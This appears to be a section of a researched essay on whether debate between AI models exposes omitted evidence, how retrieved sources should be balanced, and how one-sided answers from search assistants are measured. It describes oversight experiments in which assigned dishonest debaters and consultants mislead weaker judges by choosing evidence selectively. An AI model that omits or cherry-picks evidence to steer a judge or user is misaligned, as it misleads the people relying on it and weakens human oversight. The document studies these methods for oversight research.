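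## Whether a debate between models exposes omitted evidence

Searching again may turn up a document that an earlier run missed, but the procedure doesn't reward a system for finding it. A debate does, because the system that convinces the judge wins. Each debater selects evidence as one-sidedly as the clever arguer with the diamond box, and the hope is that two selections with opposite slants will together show the judge what matters.

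In many debate experiments, the judge's only disadvantage is that the debaters have read something the judge hasn't. These experiments therefore test whether competition exposes evidence that one side would benefit from omitting.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate as an oversight method, tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two programs were given the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, received only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, taking turns to reveal single pixels. They couldn't misreport a pixel, but they could choose whichever ones helped their case. After four or six pixels, the judge scored the two digits, and the program with the higher-scoring digit won.

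The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, so its accuracy with random pixels serves as a baseline:

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest program's wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest program's wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's abstract compares the first and last columns, but part of the improvement between them comes from an easier task. The judge had to choose among ten digits with random pixels but only two with a committed liar. This was partly offset because the researchers tried all nine false digits on each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. The middle column is a closer comparison, because the judge chose from all ten digits and any wrong choice was a win for the liar. Debate still helped, by 11.5 points with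 four pixels and 15 with six, even though half of the pixels came from a program trying to mislead the judge.

The result was also affected by a rule that the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the written stroke. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The honest program could detect the blank space where the rest of the 8 should have been, but the rule didn't let it point there. A source filter could have the same effect on a debate about documents if it removed the kind of evidence one side needs to reply.

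### When rival advocates bring out the facts

In Milgrom and Roberts's economic model, interested parties can withhold facts but can't lie. Whether competition between them brings out all the relevant facts depends on how much the decision maker knows and how far the parties' interests conflict.

Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is well informed and thinks strategically. For example, the parent might know that 20 relevant documents exist and that an advocate of the phone ban is choosing which ones to show. The advocate would show every favourable document, so if only 14 appear, the parent can infer that the other six are unfavourable, and the advocate gains nothing by leaving them out.

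A parent who doesn't know how many documents exist, or who takes the visible ones at face value, can't reason this way. Adding a second advocate doesn't always help. For example, one advocate might sell lockable phone pouches to schools while the other sells software that restricts phones in class. They compete for the same budget, but neither wants the parent to see a study that found no benefit from restricting phones, so both would leave it out.

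If the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them reduces or removes the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. When one advocate gains whatever the other loses, a fact that hurts one helps the other, who will reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts found that in the remaining cases the decision maker needs both competing advocates and a sophisticated scepticism about what they say.

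AI debates fit the favourable case because only one debater can win. But the debaters' interests are opposed only over the two answers they defend. Suppose one debater argues for a complete phone ban and the other for no ban, while the best evidence supports a ban for younger pupils only. A study showing this might weaken both arguments equally, and then neither debater would gain by mentioning it.

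Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, extended the analysis to parties who decide what evidence to produce, and found that competition can also reduce the amount of information. In their example, two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each firm can either say nothing or let consumers find out whether its own drug works for them. The shares of consumers who then buy from firm 1 and firm 2 are:

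| | Firm 2 says nothing | Firm 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 says nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Firm 1 discloses | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Both firms would sell more if both disclosed. But whatever its rival does, each firm sells more by saying nothing, so consumers learn nothing. If each firm could also test its rival's drug, it would want to publish the truth about that drug, and consumers could learn everything.

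The general condition is that, whatever the others have revealed, each party must be able to bring about, on its own, any more informative outcome that the whole group could produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this "Blackwell-connected", after the statistician David Blackwell. When the condition holds, competing parties never reveal less than they would have by cooperating. This is because, if cooperation would have revealed more, at least one party must prefer that fuller outcome, and that party could have produced it alone, so it would have done so already.

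The theorem assumes that evidence costs nothing to produce and that nobody can drown out a rival's evidence with useless messages. Neither assumption is safe for search agents, because every query costs money and their readers have limited patience. On costs, Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a more encouraging 1999 result by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. When gathering information takes effort that an employer can't observe, two advocates with opposed interests serve the employer better than one unbiased investigator. This supports the intuition that an AI opponent would search harder for objections than a writer told to be fair.

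### Stories that the judge could not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate on text instead of pixels. They used difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Most of the debaters were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine.

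The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions them. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge couldn't just trust the expert. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They saw less of the story in debates, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies, so the better result didn't come from reading more of it.

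When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones.

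| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Right answers after debate | Right answers after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% |

Without help from experts, the human judges in the second experiment would have scored 60% and the language model 48%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is consistent with the idea that skill at selecting evidence is dangerous when there is only one advocate but useful when two argue against each other.

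The judges' mistakes are more informative about omission than the averages. Michael and colleagues recorded what went wrong in every case where a judge chose the wrong answer, sometimes listing several causes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (13 of 25), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong (11 of 24), the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. These counts are inferred from the published percentages.

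So an opponent removed deliberate concealment as a cause of omission, but in those 11 cases the honest debaters still failed to present something important, even though they had the entire story and every reason to use it. Khan and colleagues found much the same with AI debaters. When a debate ended in a mistake, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve, although they note that dishonest debaters would improve too. Evidence was also easy to find in both experiments, because the debaters searched a story of a few thousand words rather than the web. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work as well on, for example, a scientific question that depends on published research.

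Judges also contributed to the errors. In 38% of the mistaken debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

### When the judge can read the documents

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and several language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, it also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. On questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone.

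This pattern suggests that much of debate's benefit in the story experiments came from showing the judge text that had been hidden. If so, developers should first consider giving the judge the text. All 20 documents on the phone ban would easily fit into a current model's input, and a writing model that read them all would probably do better than one that read only a debate quoting from them. Debate is more promising when the material is too long for the judge, or when the judge has little time to read, such as a parent with only ten minutes.

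Consultancy is an artificial comparison, though, because developers don't normally tell an assistant to defend an answer it would have rejected. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer the model would have given by itself. Judges were about as likely to believe this consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also doubted right answers somewhat more. This is closer to the parent's situation because it compares an ordinary assistant that has a sincere but possibly mistaken view with the same assistant facing an opponent.

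### Judges who already have an opinion

The readers of those stories began with no view about the answer, but most people already have a view on a contested subject. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers gave it reference sources to cite.

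| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The final gap between debate and consultancy was clear for judges with mainstream beliefs but could have been due to chance for the sceptics. Hearing the other side protected people from a one-sided selection of evidence, even when it didn't teach them anything new. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end.

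In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used newer models and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no special access to documents. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

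The title claims slightly more than these numbers support. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Final accuracy is what matters to a reader, and it differed by about nine points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point gap between groups of that size could be due to chance. The evidence that debate helped people improve on their own earlier answers is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

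Results for AI judges were mixed. In the condition without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that fall was not statistically clear. These results matter for a search assistant because the judge in an automated system would usually be another model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why some AI judges benefit from debate and others don't, based on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic read the answer and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

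Adding the critic improved the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models, though one of them gained only seven points with a simpler prompt. It made no detectable difference for the other two pairs. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

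They also found that the first criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. For the parent's question, a developer might therefore get most of the value from one critic that reads the draft, searches for objections and reports what it finds. By the same reasoning, the writing model would have to open the documents the critic cited.

Accuracy can't be the measure on contested questions that have no right answer. The user study *Argumentative Experience* (Shi et al., 2024) looked at people's attitudes instead. It compared a debate among several personas, all played by a language model, with a search system that retrieved material for two stances. The debate did more to reduce people's confirmation bias and their conviction about their initial opinions. But people can become less certain without becoming better informed, so the study doesn't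 show which system omitted less evidence.

### Two debaters with the same gap

In the story experiments, both debaters always had access to the evidence that settled the question. Debaters in a search assistant may not. Suppose a source filter removes all six documents that oppose the phone ban, and two debaters search what remains. The debater arguing against the ban has an incentive to find an objection, but every document it can open supports the ban.

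The opposing debater can still attack weak reasoning, draw on its training, or quote caveats in the supporting documents, such as a study's admission that it followed only three schools. But an objection from memory comes without a source. Khan and colleagues had good reason to tell their judges to trust only verified quotations, since a dishonest debater could otherwise have invented a different story. Under the same rule, a true objection would carry little weight if the filter had removed its source. If one model plays both debaters, they will also have the same gaps in memory.

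The debate could then leave the parent worse off than a plain one-sided answer, because an opponent's failure to find anything looks like evidence. Say the parent thinks it equally likely that a serious objection to the ban exists and that none does, and that an opponent with full access would find an existing objection 90% of the time. If the opponent finds nothing, the probability that an objection exists falls from 50% to

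0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9%

If a filter has hidden the objection from both debaters, the opponent would have found nothing in either case, and the probability should stay at 50%. A parent who thinks there is an even chance of such a filter should arrive at

0.55 / (0.55 + 1) = 35%

where 0.55 is the average of 0.1 and 1. An opponent's silence is therefore worth about as much as its access to the evidence. Adding a third or fourth debater with the same access wouldn't change this.

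Two debaters with the same filtered collection satisfy the condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica identified, because each can reveal any document that the other can. But the theorem guarantees only that competition won't reveal less than the debaters would have chosen to reveal together. Evidence can still be omitted, because neither debater can reveal a document that is missing from the collection.

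The obvious remedy is to give the debaters different sources, but this can create a new gap. The following table assumes that each debater reveals every document that helps its case and no others:

| Documents the ban's supporter can open | Documents the ban's opponent can open | What the judge sees | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | All 20 | 14 supporting, 6 opposing | +0.4 |
| 14 supporting | The same 14 supporting | 14 supporting | +1.0 |
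| 14 supporting | 6 opposing | 14 supporting, 6 opposing | +0.4 |
| 7 supporting | The other 7 supporting and 6 opposing | 7 supporting, 6 opposing | +0.08 |

In the last row, the debaters can together open all 20 documents, but half of the supporting ones stay hidden because only the opponent has them. The drug firms had the same problem when neither could test its rival's product. It would be better for the two debaters to search separately, through different indexes if possible, and then both read everything either had found. That would keep the larger pool of evidence and let each side expose evidence the other leaves out.

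Debate is more useful when the missing documents are in the collection but rank too low for the writing model to receive them. This was common when Chen and Choi searched a web snapshot, so an opponent that wrote its own queries and read further down the ranking could recover many of the missing perspectives. Unlike a stance quota, debate wouldn't need labeled documents. On Wikipedia, even a larger pool of results often lacked a perspective, so an opponent would more often fail to find the missing evidence.

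### Varying what the debaters can reach

Some multi-agent systems give debaters different access to evidence. In the role-based debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an "evidence reader" can use the supporting text, while agents without access rely on their role and on what the others have said. A sceptic without the text could notice an inconsistency in the reader's argument but couldn't tell that the reader had skipped a paragraph.

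*Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that comes closer to what is needed to expose omitted evidence. One debater uses retrieval-augmented generation and the other uses a search tool. After each round, both rewrite their queries based on the other's last answer and retrieve again, so one side's objection can lead the other to new documents. The instructions also let the judge answer "not enough info" when the evidence is unclear or inconsistent. This option is useful when both debaters might be missing the same evidence, because a judge who must name a winner can't report that evidence is missing.

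The timing of the searches matters too. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes three rules for debates about the accuracy of long answers. Under one, each agent decides whether to search before the first round, and a second round with compulsory searching follows only if the agents disagree. This saves money on easy questions. On the parent's question, however, agents that had all read the same one-sided pages would agree in the first round, and the debate would end before any agent had looked for evidence for the other side.

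To show what happens when both debaters lack the same evidence, an experiment needs to vary their access to sources and also include a single model that receives everything the two debaters found. Without that model, if two debaters with different sources did better than two with the same sources, the reason might be the debate or just the larger number of documents.

An experiment on the shared gap could use stories like those Michael and colleagues used. For each question, the researchers would mark the sentences that settle the answer, then run the debate under four conditions, with those sentences available to both debaters, only the honest one, only the dishonest one, or neither. The judge would give an answer and a level of confidence, or could say that the evidence was insufficient. The most important comparison would be between judges' confidence when both debaters had the decisive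 sentences and when neither did. If judges were just as confident without them, debate would be making a gap in the evidence harder to notice. Michael and colleagues point out that their stories are in the public domain and were probably in GPT-4's training data, so the experiment would need new ones.

A second version could use a contested policy in an invented town, with 14 documents in favour and six against. The researchers would remove the six opposing documents from the collection both debaters use and count how many of the objections in them still reached the judge. They could run the same test on a single writer allowed to search again and on a stance quota, which would at least show that one side was missing.

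A useful additional condition would deny the debaters access to the six documents but give them a list of the pages that the system failed to open. Irving and colleagues proposed that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. With the list, the debater against the ban could argue that nobody should decide yet because neither side could open six relevant pages. It could then win, or at least avoid losing, by exposing the omission without having read the missing pages.

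## What a balanced argument should be balanced against

A debate gives both sides the same number of turns, however good their arguments are, and a stance quota gives them the same number of documents. Instead of equal space, a system could aim to match the opinions in the collection, match the strength of the evidence, or include every reasonable position.

Two cases show how much the choice matters. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, describe a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Suppose that it has 100 reviews and somebody asks what guests think of it. In the other case, somebody asks whether a scientific claim is true, and 97 of the 100 relevant studies support it. With five places to fill, the targets recommend these sets:

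| Target | Hotel with 60 positive and 40 negative reviews | Claim with 97 supporting and 3 opposing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 of either kind | 2 supporting, 2 opposing, 1 of either kind |
| Proportion to the opinions in the collection | 3 positive, 2 negative | 5 supporting |
| Proportion to the strength of the evidence | The 5 most detailed first-hand reviews, whatever their split | 5 supporting, unless the opposing studies are unusually strong |
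| Every reasonable position | At least 1 positive and 1 negative | 4 supporting and 1 opposing if the opposing view is reasonable, otherwise 5 supporting |

### Equal space for each side

Giving each side equal space makes most sense for questions of value. If most documents on school phones favour a ban, its supporters may write more or have more money for publicity, and even a real majority could be wrong about what schools ought to do. A parent who has to decide needs the best case for each side. Equal space also means the selector doesn't have to judge which side is right.

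Presenting both sides is convenient for anyone who can't judge the evidence. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who argued in 1992 that the typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check scientific claims and presents both sides instead. A program that selects studies by stance label has the same limitation, since it can tell which side a study is on but not whether the study is any good.

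For the scientific claim, equal space produces false balance. The selector would use at least two of the three opposing studies and at most three of the 97 supporting ones, and a reader couldn't tell from the five selected studies how lopsided the research was.

Giving each side equal space also rewards anyone who can create a second side. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, by people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. The plan was to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views on climate, train them in public relations, and measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If reporters give every side equal space, the views of a few such scientists can fill half an article.

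### Proportion to the opinions in the collection

As before, the Wasserstein distance measures how far a selected set is from the collection's opinions, by multiplying the share of the set that has to move by how far it moves. With positive reviews at +1 and negative ones at −1, these are the distances from the hotel's 60/40 collection:

| Five documents | What has to move | Wasserstein distance |
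|---|---|---|
| 5 positive | 40% from +1 to −1 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| 4 positive, 1 negative | 20% from +1 to −1 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| 3 positive, 2 negative | Nothing | 0 |
| 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 neutral description of the hotel | 20% from 0 to +1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 5 neutral descriptions | 60% from 0 to +1 and 40% from 0 to −1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |

The last two sets both have a stance score of 0, close to the collection's +0.2. Their Wasserstein distances differ because the set of five neutral descriptions contains none of the opinions that guests expressed.

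Agrawal and colleagues proposed this target for retrieval-augmented generation. They surveyed 36 datasets for testing such systems and found only one that tested how well the systems summarise opinions. They respond to the worry that opinion-aware retrieval would amplify fringe views by saying that they want to represent views in proportion to how common they are, rather than amplify them all equally.

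Their test system splits each document by topic, so a review that praises the pool and criticises the breakfast becomes two entries, each with its own opinion label. On reviews of three hotels, the opinions in the retrieved documents were 24% to 48% closer to those in the full set of reviews than with ordinary retrieval. Five colleagues also compared 48 pairs of answers about an online sellers' forum, without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred the new system's answer in 79%. Much of the improvement may come from the splitting, since with one of the labelling models, splitting alone produced a wider spread of opinion than splitting and labels together.

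WARP, by four of the same researchers, selects documents so that their mix of opinions matches the collection's. A language model first labels each document's opinion on a seven-point scale from −30 to +30. For each question, the system retrieves 200 candidates. If some kind of opinion is too rare among them, it can search again, for instance for the biggest complaints about breakfast. It then adds documents one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the set closest to the collection and using relevance only to break ties. For the hotel, it would start with a positive review, because that leaves a distance of 0.8 and a negative one would leave 1.2. It would then add a negative, a positive, a negative and a positive, which would change the distance to 0.2, 0.13, 0.2 and finally 0.

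A variant for collections with few documents on the topic weighs relevance against the improvement in balance. Thakur and colleagues measured these distances for sets of 20 documents, without the extra searches. On their scale the largest possible distance is 60:

| Method | Seller forums | Hotel reviews | Car reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ranking | 10.33 | 13.60 | 13.33 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 10.31 | 8.67 | 9.64 |
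| WARP, filtered by topic | 8.84 | 2.76 | 4.14 |
| WARP, relevance and balance combined | 5.86 | 4.02 | 3.41 |

The paper reports a reduction of at least 43% on every collection, but that requires choosing a suitable variant for each. On the seller forums, the version filtered by topic achieved only 14%. The combined version achieved 43%, but only 45% of the posts it selected discussed the topic of the question, about the same as with relevance ranking. On the hotel reviews, only 19% did. A set selected this way can match the balance of opinion about breakfast by including reviews of the swimming pool, which do little to answer a question about breakfast.

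The results for the topic-filtered version are more convincing. Keeping only on-topic hotel reviews reduced the distance to the target by 46%, and choosing among them by opinion reduced it much further. The same labels defined both the target and the measure of success, so the researchers checked the hotel results against reviewers' star ratings. Even in the worst case consistent with those ratings, WARP's selection was 47% closer to the target than the selection from relevance ranking.

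The improvement was harder to see in the finished answers. Five language models compared answers written from five documents. WARP's topic-filtered version beat relevance ranking on 51 questions, lost on eight and tied on 97. Maximal marginal relevance, a much simpler rule, did nearly as well, with 39 wins and eight losses. With 20 documents, maximal marginal relevance lost more often than it won, while WARP still won 27 and lost five.

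An argument that matches the balance of opinion in a collection also reproduces the collection's bias. Thakur and colleagues warn that people with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews, and that matching a biased sample can lend it "false authority". Suppose that 800 of a hotel's 1,000 guests were satisfied, and that 6% of the satisfied guests and 16% of the others wrote reviews. The hotel would have 48 positive and 32 negative reviews, a 60/40 split, although 80% of its guests were satisfied. If a proper survey exists, a developer could use its results as the target instead.

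All the researchers on both papers work at Amazon, and they tested their methods on product and service reviews and on forums for online sellers. Neither paper tests political or scientific questions, where anyone who publishes enough documents for one side would also shift the target, and the system's output would shift to match.

### Proportion to the strength of the evidence

For the scientific claim, matching the opinions and matching the evidence both lead to five supporting studies, but the two targets can give very different results. Suppose that 60 of 100 studies support a claim and 40 oppose it. As in the example of the ten findings, each study supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. If the studies are independent and none is missing, they multiply the odds on the claim by

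1.5⁶⁰ / 1.5⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325

A reader who started at even odds should now be more than 99.9% sure, even though two-fifths of the studies point the other way. An answer that split its space between the two sides in the same proportion as the studies would make the question look open. Opinions don't add up this way, because 60 guests being satisfied with their stay isn't evidence that the other 40 were.

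The best-known evidence of false balance comes from climate reporting. Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 articles that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with human contributions to global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution, an emphasis closest to what scientists thought. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 emphasised that contribution, so the newspapers became more balanced as scientists became more certain. The study counted articles and didn't measure what readers believed.

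Later coverage was much more accurate. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, examined articles that 17 newspapers in five countries published from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles relevant to the causes of climate change, 90% presented humans as the main cause, just under 6% gave false balance, and about 4% denied or played down the human role. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2004, because the newer sample covers more countries and includes letters and editorials. McAllister and colleagues note that people still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem.

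Wikipedia has a rule against false balance, known as due weight. Articles should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and a view that hardly any reliable source holds may get none. This is a compromise between counting opinions and weighing evidence, since editors count views but only in sources they consider reliable.

Somebody still has to judge how much weight each side deserves. According to Wikipedia's page on notability vs. prominence, this "requires an editorial judgment" about an idea's reliability, verifiability and general acceptance. Wikipedia's editors argue about such judgments on public discussion pages. A model that decides which side is stronger before it chooses documents leaves no record of its reasoning unless the developer asks for one. Its own leaning could determine which side it favors, and readers would mistake the result for the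 state of the evidence.

Even an expert and impartial judge can choose a skewed set of evidence if the sources were already selected. For example, a judge choosing five antidepressant trials from journal articles alone would probably choose five positive ones, whereas five trials chosen in proportion to the FDA's files would include three that were positive and two that were not.

The other targets also require judgement, because someone has to define the sides before giving them equal space, or choose the collection of documents before measuring proportions. But a reader can check a count of documents more easily than an assessment of their quality. An answer that relies on such an assessment should therefore name the review or expert report behind it, so that readers can consult it.

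### Every reasonable position

Proportional selection drops small minorities, so readers can't weigh their objections. With five places, it leaves out any side with less than a tenth of the documents, because zero is closer than one fifth to that side's true share. WARP's rule of filling one place at a time would not add an opposing study on the scientific claim until the 17th place. That omission could be serious if, for example, the claim is that a drug is safe and only the three opposing studies included pregnant women.

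This target also allows for more than two positions. Some of the hotel's guests may have slept well because their rooms were at the back, and a review that explains this is more useful than another general verdict. Once the set includes each position, the system can choose the rest by relevance or strength of evidence.

The weakness is that including a position doesn't settle how much emphasis it gets. An answer could give one sentence to the 97 studies and one to the other three. The selector also still has to make the hardest decision, which is what counts as "reasonable". If it applies the word loosely, five places won't be enough. On school phones alone, people might favour a ban all day, a ban in lessons, a ban for younger pupils, a decision by each head teacher, or no restrictions. A strict selector can exclude an unwelcome view by calling it unreasonable.

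Thakur and colleagues had the same five models judge each pair of answers under two definitions of fairness, proportion and presence. For proportion, judges were told the actual distribution of opinion and had to treat equal weight for a 10% minority and a 70% majority as misleading. For presence, they had to favour the answer with more distinct viewpoints, even if rare ones got disproportionate space. With five documents, WARP led by eight percentage points on proportion and three on presence over a method that spreads its choices widely across the opinion scale. The definition therefore changed the size of WARP's lead but not which method won. However, reviews with only two or three common levels of opinion are an easy case, because a proportional set of five will usually include all of those levels.

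### Which target suits which question

If someone asks what people think, the natural target is to give each view space in proportion to its share of the collection, provided that the collection is a fair sample of those people. For a question about what is true, the strength of the evidence is a better guide. Equal space suits a choice of values between two real options, as in a referendum. When there are more than two, it is better to include every reasonable position. Including every reasonable position is also a sensible minimum when nobody can yet say which side the research supports more strongly. The parent's question mixes facts and values, so it needs more than one of these targets.

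People may also disagree about which kind of question they face. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought reporters should give both sides equal weight on political and social issues but not on scientific ones. Yet they examined 367 articles on what to do about global warming and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They called this bias too, because in their view scientists agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary.

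In Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), the journalist John Fleck objected that this confuses what science has found with what people should do about it. He pointed out that Maxwell Boykoff had since criticised a presidential debate moderator for a similar confusion. The moderator had asked candidates whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". Boykoff said that scientists clearly agreed about the human cause, but that the seriousness of the threat was a judgement call. Fleck accepted that the 2004 paper had found a real problem in how newspapers described the science.

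Fleck's distinction is sound, but it doesn't make every policy argument a matter of values. Whether voluntary measures would cut emissions by a given amount is a factual question, and the evidence on it could be lopsided even if people disagree about how much the cut is worth.

Each side also has a reason to prefer one label. The side with weak evidence can claim half the space if a question counts as a matter of opinion, and a policy's supporters can leave out objections based on values if the policy counts as settled science. A model that sorts questions into kinds before it searches could therefore exclude documents much as a source filter does. If it treated the parent's question as purely factual, it might never search for the head teacher's essay on who should decide. A safer design would split the question into parts, search for each separately, and show the parent which parts it had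 treated as factual.

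## How viewpoint coverage is measured

The usual quality scores measure whether the documents are relevant to the question, whether the answer is relevant to the question, and whether the documents support the answer's claims. They don't measure whether the answer meets the developer's target for viewpoint coverage, whichever target that is. A faithful summary of five articles in favour of a phone ban can get full marks on all three measures.

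Dhole and colleagues applied scores of this kind to deliberately one-sided arguments, so a high score meant the model had argued one case well. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that factuality checks can't penalise a report for what it omits. To penalise omissions, their benchmark builds a tree of related facts from Wikipedia and checks how many of them a report covers. The best of 16 research agents, Claude Opus 5 with web search, scored 57%. But the tree organises facts by topic, so a report could cover every branch and still take one side throughout.

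### Averages and single sentences

The stance score directly measures which side an answer takes, but its average can hide one-sided answers. Five wholly supporting answers and five wholly opposing ones average 0, and so do ten answers that each present both sides. Averaging the absolute scores gives 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. But an answer that avoids the question also scores 0. The labels in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) address this by separating answers that give both sides from those that avoid the question.

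A different test uses the statements within each answer and counts the answer as one-sided unless it has at least one statement for and one against. An answer with 141 statements in favour of a phone ban and one against would therefore not count as one-sided, even though its stance score across those statements would be +0.99.

### The DeepTRACE audit

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this test to public search assistants and research agents, all with web search on. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon.org and worded them to lean one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as agreeing with the position implied by the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. It also rated each answer's confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers called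 an answer overconfident if it was one-sided and rated 5 for confidence.

These are the results as of 27 August 2025. The last two columns also include answers to 135 specialist questions:

| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements per answer | Relevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 141.6 | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 52.7 | 45.5% |
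| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30.1 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 34.9 | 41.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 23.9 | 12.4% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 36.7 | 13.2% |

Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions, and over 90% of its answers were very confident. Its deep research mode was one-sided less often and very confident less often.

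Some of the differences between products may come from the test itself. Long answers have more chances to pass. If each statement had a 2% chance of opposing the question's position, 94% of answers with 142 statements would contain at least one opposing statement, but only 38% of answers with 24 statements would. The test also counts an answer as one-sided if all its statements are neutral. With 13% of its 37 statements relevant, a typical Copilot answer had only about five that addressed the question, so some of the 94.8% of Copilot answers counted as one-sided could have hardly taken a position. Sampling error matters less, but with 168 questions, each rate near the middle of the table has a margin of error of about seven points. That is enough to make the gap between GPT-5 and YouChat uncertain, but not the gap between GPT-5 and Copilot.

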